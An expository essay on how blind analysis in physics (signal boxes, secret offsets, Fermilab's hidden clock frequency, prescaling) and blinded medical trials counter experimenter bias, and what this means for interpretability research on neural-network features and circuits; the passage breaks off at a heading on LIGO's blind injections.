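# Blind analysis in physics and blinded trials in medicine as models for interpretability research

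## How expectations bias results, and what interpretability researchers study

In blind analysis, scientists do not see the result of a measurement until they have settled how to calculate it. The practice is routine in several branches of physics. Medicine has a related practice, the blinded clinical trial, in which patients, doctors or the people who judge the outcome do not know who received the drug and who a placebo. Physicists and medical researchers adopted these practices for much the same reason: people who expect a particular answer tend to arrive at it more often than they should, even when they are honest and careful.

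Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a younger field whose standards are still changing. The same person often proposes an explanation of part of a network, picks the data to test it, and judges whether the results support it. Physicists and trial designers have spent decades trying to separate these roles.

### How an honest researcher gets a biased result

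Experimenter's bias is the usually unintended influence of a researcher's expectations or hopes on a result, and is distinct from fraud. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines it for that field as an unintended influence on a measurement towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, who called for wider use of blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015), stress that these biases arise even when researchers are seeking the truth or, in a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, when a good mentor wants to help a student write a strong thesis.

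Much of the bias enters while people look for mistakes. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how an analysis often ends. The physicist extracts a result and compares it with accepted theory or other experiments. If it disagrees, the physicist looks for a bug, probably finds one (complicated analyses usually contain some), fixes it, and keeps searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Each step is sensible on its own. The mistake is to stop when the answer looks right instead of when the physicist honestly believes that no substantial error is left.

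For example, suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, but the accepted value in textbooks is 12. A physicist measures the quantity, and her analysis contains two errors, one that adds 2 and one that subtracts 2. They cancel, so her first answer is 10. Because this is below the accepted value, she looks for a mistake, finds the error that subtracts 2, and corrects it. Her answer is now 12, which agrees with the textbooks, so she stops looking. She fixed a real mistake, but her answer is less accurate because the other error remains.

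The order in which she finds the errors hardly matters. If she had first found the error that adds 2, her answer would have dropped to 8. She would have searched harder, found the other error, and come back to 10. Because 10 still disagrees with 12, she would then have looked for a third error that does not exist. An analyst who could not see the answer would not have known whether it disagreed with 12, so he would have finished his checks, fixed both errors and reported 10, provided the checks were good enough to catch both. Hiding the answer does not itself find errors, and Oser (2010) warns in *Blind Analyses*, a physics lecture, that a blind analysis can be wrong like any other.

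A similar case occurred in physics in 1915, when Einstein and de Haas magnetised an iron cylinder and measured how much it twisted, in order to find the ratio of its magnetism to its angular momentum. The theory of the day predicted a ratio of 1 in suitable units, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is 2. According to Oser, they knew about the apparatus's problems with stray magnetic fields, misalignment and saturation, but thought they had these under control once their result agreed with the theory. Others repeated the experiment, removed the sources of error one by one, and converged on 2.

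*Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) uses the term asymmetric attention for the habit of checking unexpected results more closely than expected ones. In a 2004 study, observers followed three molecular-biology laboratories through 165 experiments. When a result did not match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment in 88% of cases. Odd results often do come from botched procedures, but the scientists gave expected results little or no scrutiny. A 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found that over one in ten p-values were wrong (a p-value is the chance of a result at least this striking if there is no real effect). Of the errors large enough to change whether a finding counted as significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. Some of that imbalance may arise because journals publish significant findings more readily, so errors in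 the other direction are less likely to appear in print.

Evidence from physics suggests that expectations bias results, but it is contested. Oser shows the measurement histories of four particle properties, in which new measurements are much closer to the average of earlier ones than to the value physicists eventually settled on. The total misfit (chi-squared) is about 131 for the earlier average and about 250 for the final value, with nearly the same number of measurements. This pattern would appear if each laboratory stopped checking when its result matched its predecessors'. But *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) points out that the large shifts in these histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, which indicates that the experimenters had switched to a very different technique. Laboratories that share a technique may share its flaws, so their results could agree without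 any bias from expectations. Roodman gives the example of published measurements of the ratio of two B-meson lifetimes, which agree so well that chance alone would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. He draws no conclusion against any individual result, but argues that the mere possibility of bias is a problem because nobody can estimate its size as they would for an ordinary source of error.

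### Too many open choices

An analysis without errors can also give a biased result. Most analyses leave room for judgement about which data points to drop, where to set a threshold and when to stop collecting data. Researcher degrees of freedom are the analysis choices that stay open while the researcher can see how each one changes the result. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) lists several for cosmology, including whether to keep outlying data and whether to publish now or wait for more data.

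A statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate passes a worthless explanation one time in twenty. If a researcher tries it on 20 worthless explanations, and the tries are independent, the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 64%. Nuzzo describes a journalist and a filmmaker who exploited this on purpose. They took 18 measurements on 15 people, a few of whom had eaten extra chocolate, and reported the three significant results as proof that chocolate is good for you.

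This can happen without running 20 tests. Oser invents a graduate student, Igor, who has about 2,500 particle events and ten quantities measured on each. Simulations suggest that he should discard events in which a quantity exceeds about 0.9, but they don't show whether 0.88 or 0.92 is the better threshold. So for each quantity, Igor picks the threshold in that range that makes his hoped-for signal largest. Each choice is defensible, but when Oser simulated the procedure on 1,000 fake data sets that contained no signal, the chance of a "three-sigma" result, the level at which physicists start to take a result seriously, rose from 0.2% to 4.5%.

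Statisticians can correct for multiple tries. With 20 tries, requiring an explanation to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. The correction requires knowing how many tries there were, and that number is often lost. Oser gives the example of 200 researchers who each test a different drug at the 0.1% level. If 199 of the drugs are useless, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of those passes, and readers of the paper reporting it never hear about the other tests.

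Uneven checking and open analysis choices can bias results in different directions. Barlow notes that the bias in particle physics is against claiming a departure from accepted theory, because physicists stop looking for bugs once their result agrees with it. In fields that reward new findings, open choices bias results towards whatever counts as a new finding.

### What interpretability researchers study

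A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on data. Its designers specify how it learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies internal mechanisms.

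Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. A language model splits text into short pieces, and every layer produces a list of activations for each piece. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, each list has 768 entries. Single entries, or units, tend to respond to several unrelated things, so trying to work out what each one stands for mostly fails. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that are claimed to stand for something. A direction is a particular pattern across the whole list. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold many more features than its lists have entries, provided that only a few are active at a time.

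The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a small number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the procedure roughly as follows. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one feature and most entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where b is a fixed list and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for too much activity in z. The researcher chooses the weight of that penalty. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's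 components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

An SAE's rewriting of a model's activations loses information, sometimes a lot. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

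After finding a feature, a researcher has to interpret it and then test the interpretation. The simplest way to interpret a feature is to read its top activating texts, the passages in a collection that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Probing starts with a concept instead. The researcher labels examples of the concept and trains a simple classifier to recognise it from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses that information.

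Other tests interfere with the network while it runs. In ablation, researchers delete a component or set it to zero to see what the model can no longer do. A null result is hard to interpret because another part of the network may take over the component's job. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italian prompt into the French one changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test doesn't show whether the component also carries the information that the answer is a city, since that is the same for both prompts. In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes and observe how the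 text changes.

### Four choices about one feature

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis. They rate the evidence for a label as weak if it comes only from selected texts that activate the feature, moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger if the label also survives deliberately difficult counterexamples. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions. The following invented example shows how a well-meaning researcher can do this.

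Suppose an SAE has a feature that is active on words beginning with the letter e, except "elephant". Such gaps occur in SAEs because the training penalty favours few active features. If the SAE already has a separate feature for "elephant", that feature can also encode the first letter, and the general feature stays off. A researcher who knows none of this tries to work out what the general feature represents.

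She first has to decide which texts to read. In a collection of news stories, the top of the list might include "election", "economy" and "Europe", and she could reasonably write down "politics and economics". In children's stories she would see "egg", "ear" and "elf". She would not notice the missing "elephant" in either collection, because a list of texts on which a feature is strong cannot include cases where it should be active but is not. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which data set the texts came from.

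A researcher can also bias her results by revising a label to fit the exceptions she finds. The label "words beginning with e" is a bold claim that could prove false. If it fails on "elephant", she can change it to "words beginning with e, except elephant", and keep adding exceptions as she finds them. Each change makes the label fit better but makes it less of a prediction.

The choice of metric matters as much. Suppose the feature is active on 100 words in her collection, 95 of which begin with e, and the collection contains 500 words beginning with e. The label "begins with e" is right for 95% of the words on which the feature is active, but the feature is active on only 19% of the e-words. Both measures are reasonable, and a researcher who has seen both results will be tempted to find the one that fits her expectations more natural.

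Finally, she chooses the prompts for the ablation test. If she deletes the feature and asks the model for an animal that begins with e, it may still answer "elephant" through the separate feature she left alone. If she asks for a vegetable instead, the deletion might change the answer. Uneven checking affects this step too. If the test fails, she will suspect the prompt, quite possibly with reason, and try another, but if it succeeds, she is less likely to ask whether deleting an unrelated feature would have had the same effect.

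A study with four choices and three reasonable options for each has 81 possible versions, and making many comparisons can produce apparent findings by chance alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this using 300 film-review sentences and a version of BERT with random, untrained weights. Many combinations of layer and direction correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% level, although the network has learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of the time, with no correction for multiple tests, found apparently meaningful brain activity in a dead fish. A standard correction should remove the BERT results, but the paper argues that harder cases remain, in which several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well.

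Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the conclusions of circuit analysis depend on the analyst's choices. The study used GPT-2 small on a standard task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the metric, the ablation method and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from published software or papers. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a plain statement of where in the network the behaviour sits and how widely it is spread. Two analyses drawn at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The metric was the most influential choice, but holding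 it constant only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to about 27%, less than for random subsets of the same size, so the circuits do carry information. The study is also a single-author preprint on one small model and one task, and more than half of the planned analyses yielded no circuit. No analyst in the study was steering towards a preferred answer, so the figures describe how much room an analyst would have to do so.

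### Who does not know what, until when

Blinding means withholding from a particular person a particular piece of information that could sway that person's decisions. Calling a study "blind" tells readers little unless they also know who was kept from knowing what, and until when. In a drug trial, the nurse who measures blood pressure may not know which treatment each patient took until all the measurements are in, while the pharmacist who packed the pills has known from the start. When Frank Dunnington measured a property of the electron in 1932, he was himself blinded to an angle in his own apparatus.

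A key holder other than the analyst has to keep the withheld information. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a blog post on blinding in psychology, describes a minimum of two parties, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. In the article by MacCoun and Perlmutter that Christensen quotes, the key holder is one of the investigators or, more typically, a computer program.

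Researchers must choose carefully what to withhold, because a blinded analyst still has to find mistakes. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* objects that blinding can severely inhibit the search for systematic errors, which push every measurement the same way, and can hide unexpected events. A common response is to withhold very little. *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, a study of the expansion of the universe, aims to hide as little information as possible while still counteracting the bias. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* adds that there is no need to hide calibration data, or how the result changes when the analysis changes. The physicist in the example could have known that a repair raised her answer by 2, but she should not have known whether that brought it closer to 12.

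Blinding directly addresses uneven checking, because an analyst who cannot compare the answer with the accepted one cannot stop checking when the two agree. The analyst still has choices to make, but cannot see which option produces the finding and so cannot favor it. This protection ends once the analyst sees the answer. Someone who completes 20 blind analyses, looks at all 20 answers and publishes the best one again has a 64% chance of a false positive. For this reason, Oser's definition of blind analysis requires the analyst to commit in advance to publishing whatever result appears.

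Unblinding is when the key holder reveals the withheld information. The analysis is not supposed to change after that, but sometimes it has to, because the revealed answer is physically absurd and somebody forgot a correction. Oser advises publishing the blind answer with an explanation of why it is wrong, alongside the corrected answer, which should no longer be called blind.

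## Hiding the answer in physics: signal boxes and secret offsets

In 1932, Frank Dunnington needed the angle between the electron source and the detector in his apparatus to calculate the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could make corrections and check his equipment without knowing what ratio his data implied. Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, quotes his warning that it is easier than people realise to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

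For decades, most physicists did not follow his example. They could see a running estimate of the answer while they were still choosing which data to keep. One exception was a group at the University of California at Irvine, which tested Newton's law of gravity in 1985. They placed heavy masses far from a sensitive balance and a 43-gram mass close to it, so that moving them should hardly change the force on the balance if Newton was right. They wanted to detect departures as small as one part in 10,000, but they knew the small mass only to within one part in 100. Someone outside the group kept the exact value until the analysis was complete.

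Hiding one part of a modern particle experiment is rarely enough, and physicists often need to calibrate the whole detector while the analysis is under way. They therefore began to hide some of the data or the calculated result instead. Klein and Roodman date the modern practice to about 1990 and the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, although physicists had discussed the idea at least ten years earlier. The practice then spread steadily. The BABAR collaboration, which studied particles called B mesons in California, had reservations at first, but Roodman reports that blind analysis became its standard method.

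### The hidden signal box

A hidden signal box is the region of the data where a signal would appear, which researchers don't look at until they have fixed their analysis. The experiment E791 used one to search for a neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron. Current theory predicts that this decay is far too rare to see, so even a few genuine examples would be a major discovery. *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, by Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues, describes the best-documented use of a hidden signal box, in E791's successor, E871.

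The physicists knew where to look because they could calculate two quantities for every muon and electron that seemed to come from the same point. One is the mass of the particle that would have produced the pair, which should equal the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV (physicists express masses in units of energy). The other is the pair's sideways momentum relative to the kaon's path, which should be close to zero. If an unseen particle had carried off some of the energy, the two quantities would usually differ from these values.

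Before choosing their selection criteria, Ambrose and colleagues hid from themselves every event with a mass between 490 and 505 MeV and a squared sideways momentum below 100 (MeV/c)². They could still see events outside this region, with masses above 485 MeV and squared momenta up to 900 (MeV/c)². They also had simulations, and they could work out how many kaons they had observed from a large sample of ordinary kaon decays into two pions.

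The physicists used the visible events to learn what could imitate the signal. Kaons often decay into a pion, an electron and an undetected neutrino, and the pion can then turn into a muon. If the detector measures everything correctly, such an event has a mass of at most 489.3 MeV, just below the closed region. But an electron occasionally bounces off material at the front of the detector, which can make the measured mass too high. In both simulations and visible events, the physicists found that the muon in these cases tends to have much more momentum than the electron, and that the pair has sideways momentum in a particular direction. They used these patterns to reject such events. Without the extra criteria, they would have expected about one false event in a suitable signal region.

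They then varied the criteria together, including the borders of the final signal region, until they expected only 0.1 events from the main background. They could have reduced the background another tenfold, but that would have removed half of any real signal. They fixed all of this before processing the data again with the closed region included, and they found no events in the signal region. *Quark Mixing Matrix Studies and Lepton Flavor Violation Searches* reports that the number of events in the whole closed region agreed with the simulation.

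Finding no events in the region still let the physicists set an upper limit on the decay rate. If the true rate were high enough to produce 2.3 visible events on average, the chance of seeing none would be e^−2.3, or about 10%. They could therefore say with 90% confidence that the rate was lower than that, or fewer than one kaon in about 210 billion.

The box matters because, as Klein and Roodman point out, a physicist who looks closely at almost any event can find something unusual about it. Whether they keep or discard a doubtful event can then depend on whether they hope for a discovery or expect to find nothing. E791's physicists had good reason to worry that they might discard a real decay for being suspiciously close to the edge of the box.

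### Why the box starts too large

The final signal region in E871 covered only about 8% of the area the physicists had hidden. They could shrink the region during the analysis, but they could not have extended it beyond the hidden area, because they had already used the events outside to choose the selection criteria. A generous box therefore lets physicists choose the best border later.

The size of the box is a tradeoff. In the talk *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, Loer (2019) notes that a tight box leaves more of the nearby data visible, and those data are the best guide to what is happening inside the box. But a loose box protects against ruling out part of the signal region too early.

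In principle, a separate team should keep the answer hidden from the analysts. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (Chekanov, 2021) describes a technical team hiding the signal region while other teams design the analysis. Chekanov says that at the Large Hadron Collider, the same team usually does most of the data processing, including that of the signal region, and could look at it by accident or on purpose. In practice, then, sometimes little more than a line of code and the analysts' promise not to look keeps the answer hidden. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) likewise says that the method relies on the good faith of collaboration members.

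### Predicting what is inside

Before opening the box, physicists have to predict how many background events it contains. They usually estimate this from the sidebands, the visible regions on either side. Suppose the two sidebands, each as wide as the box, contain 12 and 8 events. If the background changes steadily from one side to the other, the box should contain about (12 + 8)/2 = 10 background events.

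This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. A random count typically varies by about its square root, so the count of 20 sideband events has an uncertainty of about 4.5, and the prediction of 10 has an uncertainty of about 2.2. The number of background events in the box also varies, by about 3.2. The combined uncertainty is about 3.9. If the physicists open the box and find 13 events, they have no evidence of a signal. If they find 25, the excess is almost four times the uncertainty and they need to explain it.

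The prediction also depends on the assumed shape of the background. With 12 and 8 events in the side regions, the shape hardly matters. A straight line predicts 10 events in the box, and a background that falls by the same factor from each region to the next predicts 9.8. But if the side regions contained 90 and 10 events, the predictions would be 50 and 30. A physicist who had seen 48 events in the box could choose whichever shape gave the answer she preferred, so she has to choose the shape before looking in the box.

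Klein and Roodman set two conditions for using a hidden box. Physicists must know where the signal would appear and what it would look like, and they must be able to estimate the background without using any events inside the box. Klein and Roodman recommend the method for every rare-decay search that meets both conditions.

### The hidden offset

A closed box is little use for measuring something that certainly exists, because physicists need to study the events to measure it. The KTeV collaboration had this problem with ε′/ε (epsilon-prime over epsilon), which describes a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter in kaon decays. They measured how often long-lived neutral kaons decay into two neutral pions relative to short-lived ones, and divided this by the same ratio for decays into two charged pions. The result is 1 − 6ε′/ε, which is 0.991 if ε′/ε is 0.0015.

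The results of two earlier experiments differed by about 2.5 standard deviations, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to perhaps 15 ten-thousandths. KTeV also had to correct its data by about 10% for kaons that the detector missed, and that correction had to be accurate to about one part in a thousand. The analysts' expectations could easily have affected the result.

KTeV used a hidden offset, an unknown constant added to the measured value and removed only at the end. Its fitting program displayed

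hidden value = s × (ε′/ε) + C,

where C was a random number and s was randomly either 1 or −1. The physicists chose a starting number for a random-number generator, which then picked C and s without showing them. C came from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, much wider than the range of plausible answers.

Suppose the measured value is 12 ten-thousandths, C is −47 and s is −1. The program displays −59. If the physicists improve a correction and the measured value rises to 14, the display changes to −61. They learn that the correction changed the answer by 2 units, but not whether it raised the answer or brought it closer to anyone's prediction.

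The physicists could still see almost everything else. Working on charged and neutral pions separately, they could compare their data with simulations, choose which events to keep and adjust the corrections. They could not combine the two sets into the ratio of ratios, because that would have revealed the answer. They removed the offset a week before announcing the result.

The physicists had to reveal s earlier because they could not fully work out their systematic errors without it. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, a critique by the physicist R. Golub, treats this as proof that the blinding was overzealous. He is probably right about hiding the sign, but C stayed secret, so they still could not tell whether a correction moved the answer towards anyone's prediction.

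An offset fails if a graph reveals the result anyway. BABAR was measuring a matter–antimatter difference that would be visible as a gap between two curves, one for B mesons and one for their antiparticles. Besides hiding the number, the collaboration reversed one of the curves and shifted both by an unknown amount. Its physicists also agreed not to draw the fitted curve over the data, and looked only at the differences between the fit and the data. By the third public result they had found a simpler method. They plotted the particles and antiparticles together, so that the gap was not visible.

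### The muon experiment's secret clock

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used its hardware to hide the answer. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength, g, is slightly more than 2, and the excess depends on every kind of particle, including any not yet discovered. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured the excess with an uncertainty of 0.54 parts per million and got a value about 3.5 standard deviations from the theoretical prediction. The Fermilab team wanted to test whether this discrepancy was real, and many physicists hoped it was.

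The experiment stores muons in a magnetic ring, where the direction of their magnetism rotates relative to their direction of flight. As it rotates, the number of high-energy particles from decaying muons rises and falls, and the physicists measure the frequency. They combine this with a measurement of the magnetic field to get the excess. The Brookhaven and Fermilab experiments both divided the work into separate analyses of the frequency and the field. At Brookhaven, each group had its own hidden offset, so the groups could talk to each other without revealing the answer.

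At Fermilab, the equipment that timed the particles ran on a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz, but its real frequency was a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, 2026). Analysts who assumed 40 MHz would get a rotation frequency between 25 and 75 parts per million too high. The hidden quantity multiplies the result instead of being added to it, but the effect is the same. The range of 50 parts per million was about twenty times the discrepancy they were checking. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), which reported the first result, states that people outside the collaboration set and monitored the secret frequency.

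Five teams analysed the rotation frequency, each with an additional secret offset in its software, so they could not compare answers and drift towards each other. Once every team had finished and other physicists had reviewed its work, the teams all switched to the same software offset. They could then see whether their answers agreed, although the clock still hid the true value from all of them.

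The final result, from 2025, combined the last data set with the earlier data and put the excess, (g − 2)/2, at 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Aguillard and colleagues report that this agrees with the Brookhaven value. Because of the blinding, the Fermilab physicists did not know when they had reached Brookhaven's number, so it is hard to argue that they stopped checking at that point. Blinding cannot show that the measurement is right, though, and the two experiments could share an error because they used the same basic technique.

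Having five teams would not have been enough to guard against bias without the offsets. Klein and Roodman consider independent analyses a good way to catch mistakes but a much less direct protection against bias. Loer explains that if every team expects to find nothing, each can independently keep inventing reasons to remove the events that look like a signal.

### Hiding samples, counts and long lists of results

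A secret offset is awkward when an experiment measures a quantity by counting events. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which detects particles from the Sun, instead removed an unknown fraction of its data, between 20% and 40%, and mixed in an unknown number of events that did not come from the Sun. The physicists could then study the events in detail without knowing the true count. Shortly before publication they reversed both changes, and the result agreed well with their earlier measurement.

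Cosmologists often have to hide a long list of numbers, known as a data vector, such as how strongly galaxies cluster at different distances. Some galaxy surveys do this by calculating the list that theory predicts for a reference universe and for one with secretly altered properties, then adding the difference to the real data. Unlike data with random numbers added, the altered data still look like they came from a possible universe, so cosmologists can test whether different parts of the list agree with each other without learning which properties the real data favor.

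With prescaling, physicists develop the analysis on a small fraction of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. The fractions vary widely. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened 0.5% of all its data and also used a hidden box. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, used 10% in an early search and excluded that part from the final result. Loer suggests about 25% for dark-matter searches but admits there is no good rule.

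A small sample may contain none of the rare backgrounds that will matter in the full data, but a large one gives the physicists more chance to tune their criteria to accidents and then count them as results. Klein and Roodman advise discarding the opened part if it exceeds about 30% of the data. The physicists should also choose the sample at random, in blocks of time if conditions change, because otherwise it might all come from a week when the detector was working well.

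Prescaling prevents analysts from fitting the criteria to chance fluctuations in the full data, but it does not hide the approximate answer. Loer notes that if two descriptions of the background fit equally well, analysts can still choose the one that gives the expected signal, so physicists often combine prescaling with a hidden box.

### How good is the evidence of past bias?

Past measurements are part of the reason for hiding the answer. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other but were 17 km/s below the modern value. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the agreement between successive measurements mainly to peer pressure. It attributes the changing estimates of how fast the universe is expanding mainly to the discovery of systematic errors, with peer pressure playing a smaller role. *A selected history of expectation bias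 in physics* describes how a physicist named Barnett responded to Einstein and de Haas's result for a magnetic ratio he was also measuring. Their value of 1 was about half the correct one. After hearing it, Barnett repeated his own experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, with a margin of error that included 1.

The four measurement histories in the previous section come from Klein and Roodman. They cover the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived neutral kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. Klein and Roodman caution that the effect is not striking and that they selected the four cases themselves.

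Golub attributes the jumps in these histories to better techniques. He disagrees with Klein and Roodman mainly about what to do when the evidence is unclear. They recommend blinding to avoid even the possibility of bias, while he considers it overkill to accept real drawbacks to solve a problem that may not exist.

The statistics of the plots do not settle whether laboratories were biased toward the previous average. The measurements were more scattered than their stated errors allow, with a chi-squared of 131 where about 83 would be normal. If laboratories had simply adjusted their results to match the previous average, the measurements should have been unusually close to it. The scatter suggests that many laboratories underestimated their errors, whether or not they were also biased. Klein and Roodman also mention results that agree too well, but one of their two examples, a fit to data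 on solar neutrinos, has a chi-squared of 70 where 81 would be normal. Chance alone would produce agreement that good about one time in five.

*Not Normal* (2016) compares repeated measurements across several fields and finds that physics results agree more when they were published at about the same time. The medical results do not show this pattern. The paper concludes that either expectations or shared methods could explain the pattern in physics.

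Better evidence would come from a case where the methods were similar but the expectations were not. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) may describe one. Astronomers' estimates of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, clustered closely around a value that a major Hubble Space Telescope project had adopted. Estimates for its neighbour, the Small Magellanic Cloud, did not become similarly clustered after 2002. If better methods had caused the clustering, one would expect it for both galaxies. This is only one comparison, but it points towards a social cause.

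### Backgrounds nobody foresaw

A closed box also hides unexpected problems in the data. During the second run of CDMSlite, a dark matter search, a source of clustered events suddenly appeared in the signal region. Loer says the team would have missed these events if it had used a hidden box. In another analysis, with a detector that had a short-circuited electrode, physicists found a significant excess of events that looked perfectly good. They investigated and concluded that their background model had probably treated the faulty electrode incorrectly.

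The dark-matter physicists responded by changing what they hid. For CDMSlite's third run, the team replaced some real events with fake ones so that they could look at the whole data set. For new detectors that they did not yet understand well enough to produce realistic fake events, the physicists planned to look at 25% of the data, use it to develop the analysis and then discard it. Physicists on PICO-60, which searches for dark matter with a chamber of superheated liquid, could see the events but not the sound measurement that best separates signal from background. This has a drawback too, because the sound might have revealed problems with the data early on.

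Klein and Roodman describe a physicist who searched for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had put the rate below one in a million decays, so his group concentrated on reducing backgrounds. Then an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the decay about once in 10,000. He could have seen the signal in his own data on the first day, but his group missed it because it trusted the earlier result. Golub uses this as an example of the harm that blinding does, but the physicist does not mention hiding any data. Blinding could make such a mistake worse, and the usual precaution is to look openly at a small sample of the data, where a signal that large would be obvious.

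### Errors found after opening

Physicists sometimes open a signal box and find obvious background events because they forgot a selection criterion. Klein and Roodman describe two acceptable responses. The collaboration can keep the events and report a weaker result, or it can apply the missing criterion and estimate how the late change affects the statistics. Ideally it decides which to do before opening the box. In either case it should report in the paper what it did after unblinding, and it must not adjust the criteria to remove or keep individual events.

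Junk and Lyons, like Oser, say that an analysis is no longer fully blind if it changes after unblinding. They also write that if reviewers discover that analysts tuned their criteria to enlarge a signal, the collaboration discards the data used for the tuning and requires new data.

The Irvine gravity group published both the result it had obtained with the hidden mass and its later improvements to the analysis. Golub presents this as publishing an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind. That seems unfair, since Klein and Roodman mention improvements, not an error, and readers could see both results.

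The main safeguard is to find errors before unblinding. At BABAR, physicists presented their work to colleagues while the answer was still hidden, and made changes in response. They unblinded the result only when a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. This lets a collaboration criticise an analysis before anyone knows whether they like the answer.

But physicists will recheck a surprising result whatever they agreed beforehand. Chekanov argues that no experiment would publish an extraordinary discovery without extensive further tests on the opened data, and calls this approach semi-blinded. He warns that a team that finds an unexpected excess may raise its estimate of its systematic errors until the excess no longer looks significant.

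### Searches without a known location

Physicists cannot hide the signal box if they do not know where the signal will be. A new particle often appears as a bump in a graph of masses, and the bump could be anywhere. These searches are especially prone to false discoveries because a random fluctuation can appear in many places, and several past bumps turned out to be artefacts. Klein and Roodman say that, of the methods they review, only dividing the data is readily usable in these searches.

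The Higgs boson was an easier case. Theory did not predict its mass, but earlier experiments had narrowed the range and physicists knew what its decays would look like. The LHC collaborations could therefore approve and fix their selection criteria before examining the signal region, and two separate experiments found the particle.

Chekanov thinks that hidden boxes are unsuitable for many other searches at the LHC, even if physicists know where to look. In collisions that produce two jets of particles, theorists can calculate the background only to within a few per cent, but the searches look for bumps of a few tenths of a per cent, so the predictions are too inaccurate to show whether the box contains one. He suggests that analysts look directly at the data and extensively check anything unusual, provided that they use standard definitions of the particles and jets, supplied by groups that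 are not involved in the search. This method doesn't use blinding, but it keeps people who want a discovery from choosing the definitions that could produce one.

Klein and Roodman say that none of their techniques, and perhaps no blind technique, works when a person examines events one at a time and decides which are signal and which are background. The person's judgement is then part of the measurement, and there is no fixed procedure to apply once the box is open.

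## Planting known signals: blind injections, salting and mock-data challenges

Hiding the answer keeps physicists from steering their analysis towards it, but they still need to know whether the analysis would have caught a signal. When E871's physicists looked at their hidden data and found nothing, they could interpret that result only because they had worked out what share of the rare decays they would have detected. Some weak points are hard to simulate, such as a committee that wrongly rejects a real discovery. Physicists can test the whole process, including the people, by planting a fake signal and seeing whether it is found and accepted.

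In a blind injection, a few people put a fake signal into real data without telling the analysts whether or when they did so. In salting, physicists regularly mix fake events into an experiment's data stream and identify them only after the analysis. In a mock-data challenge, analysts search constructed data whose contents only the organisers know. In all three, the analysts may look at all the data but aren't told what was planted.

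### LIGO's blind injections

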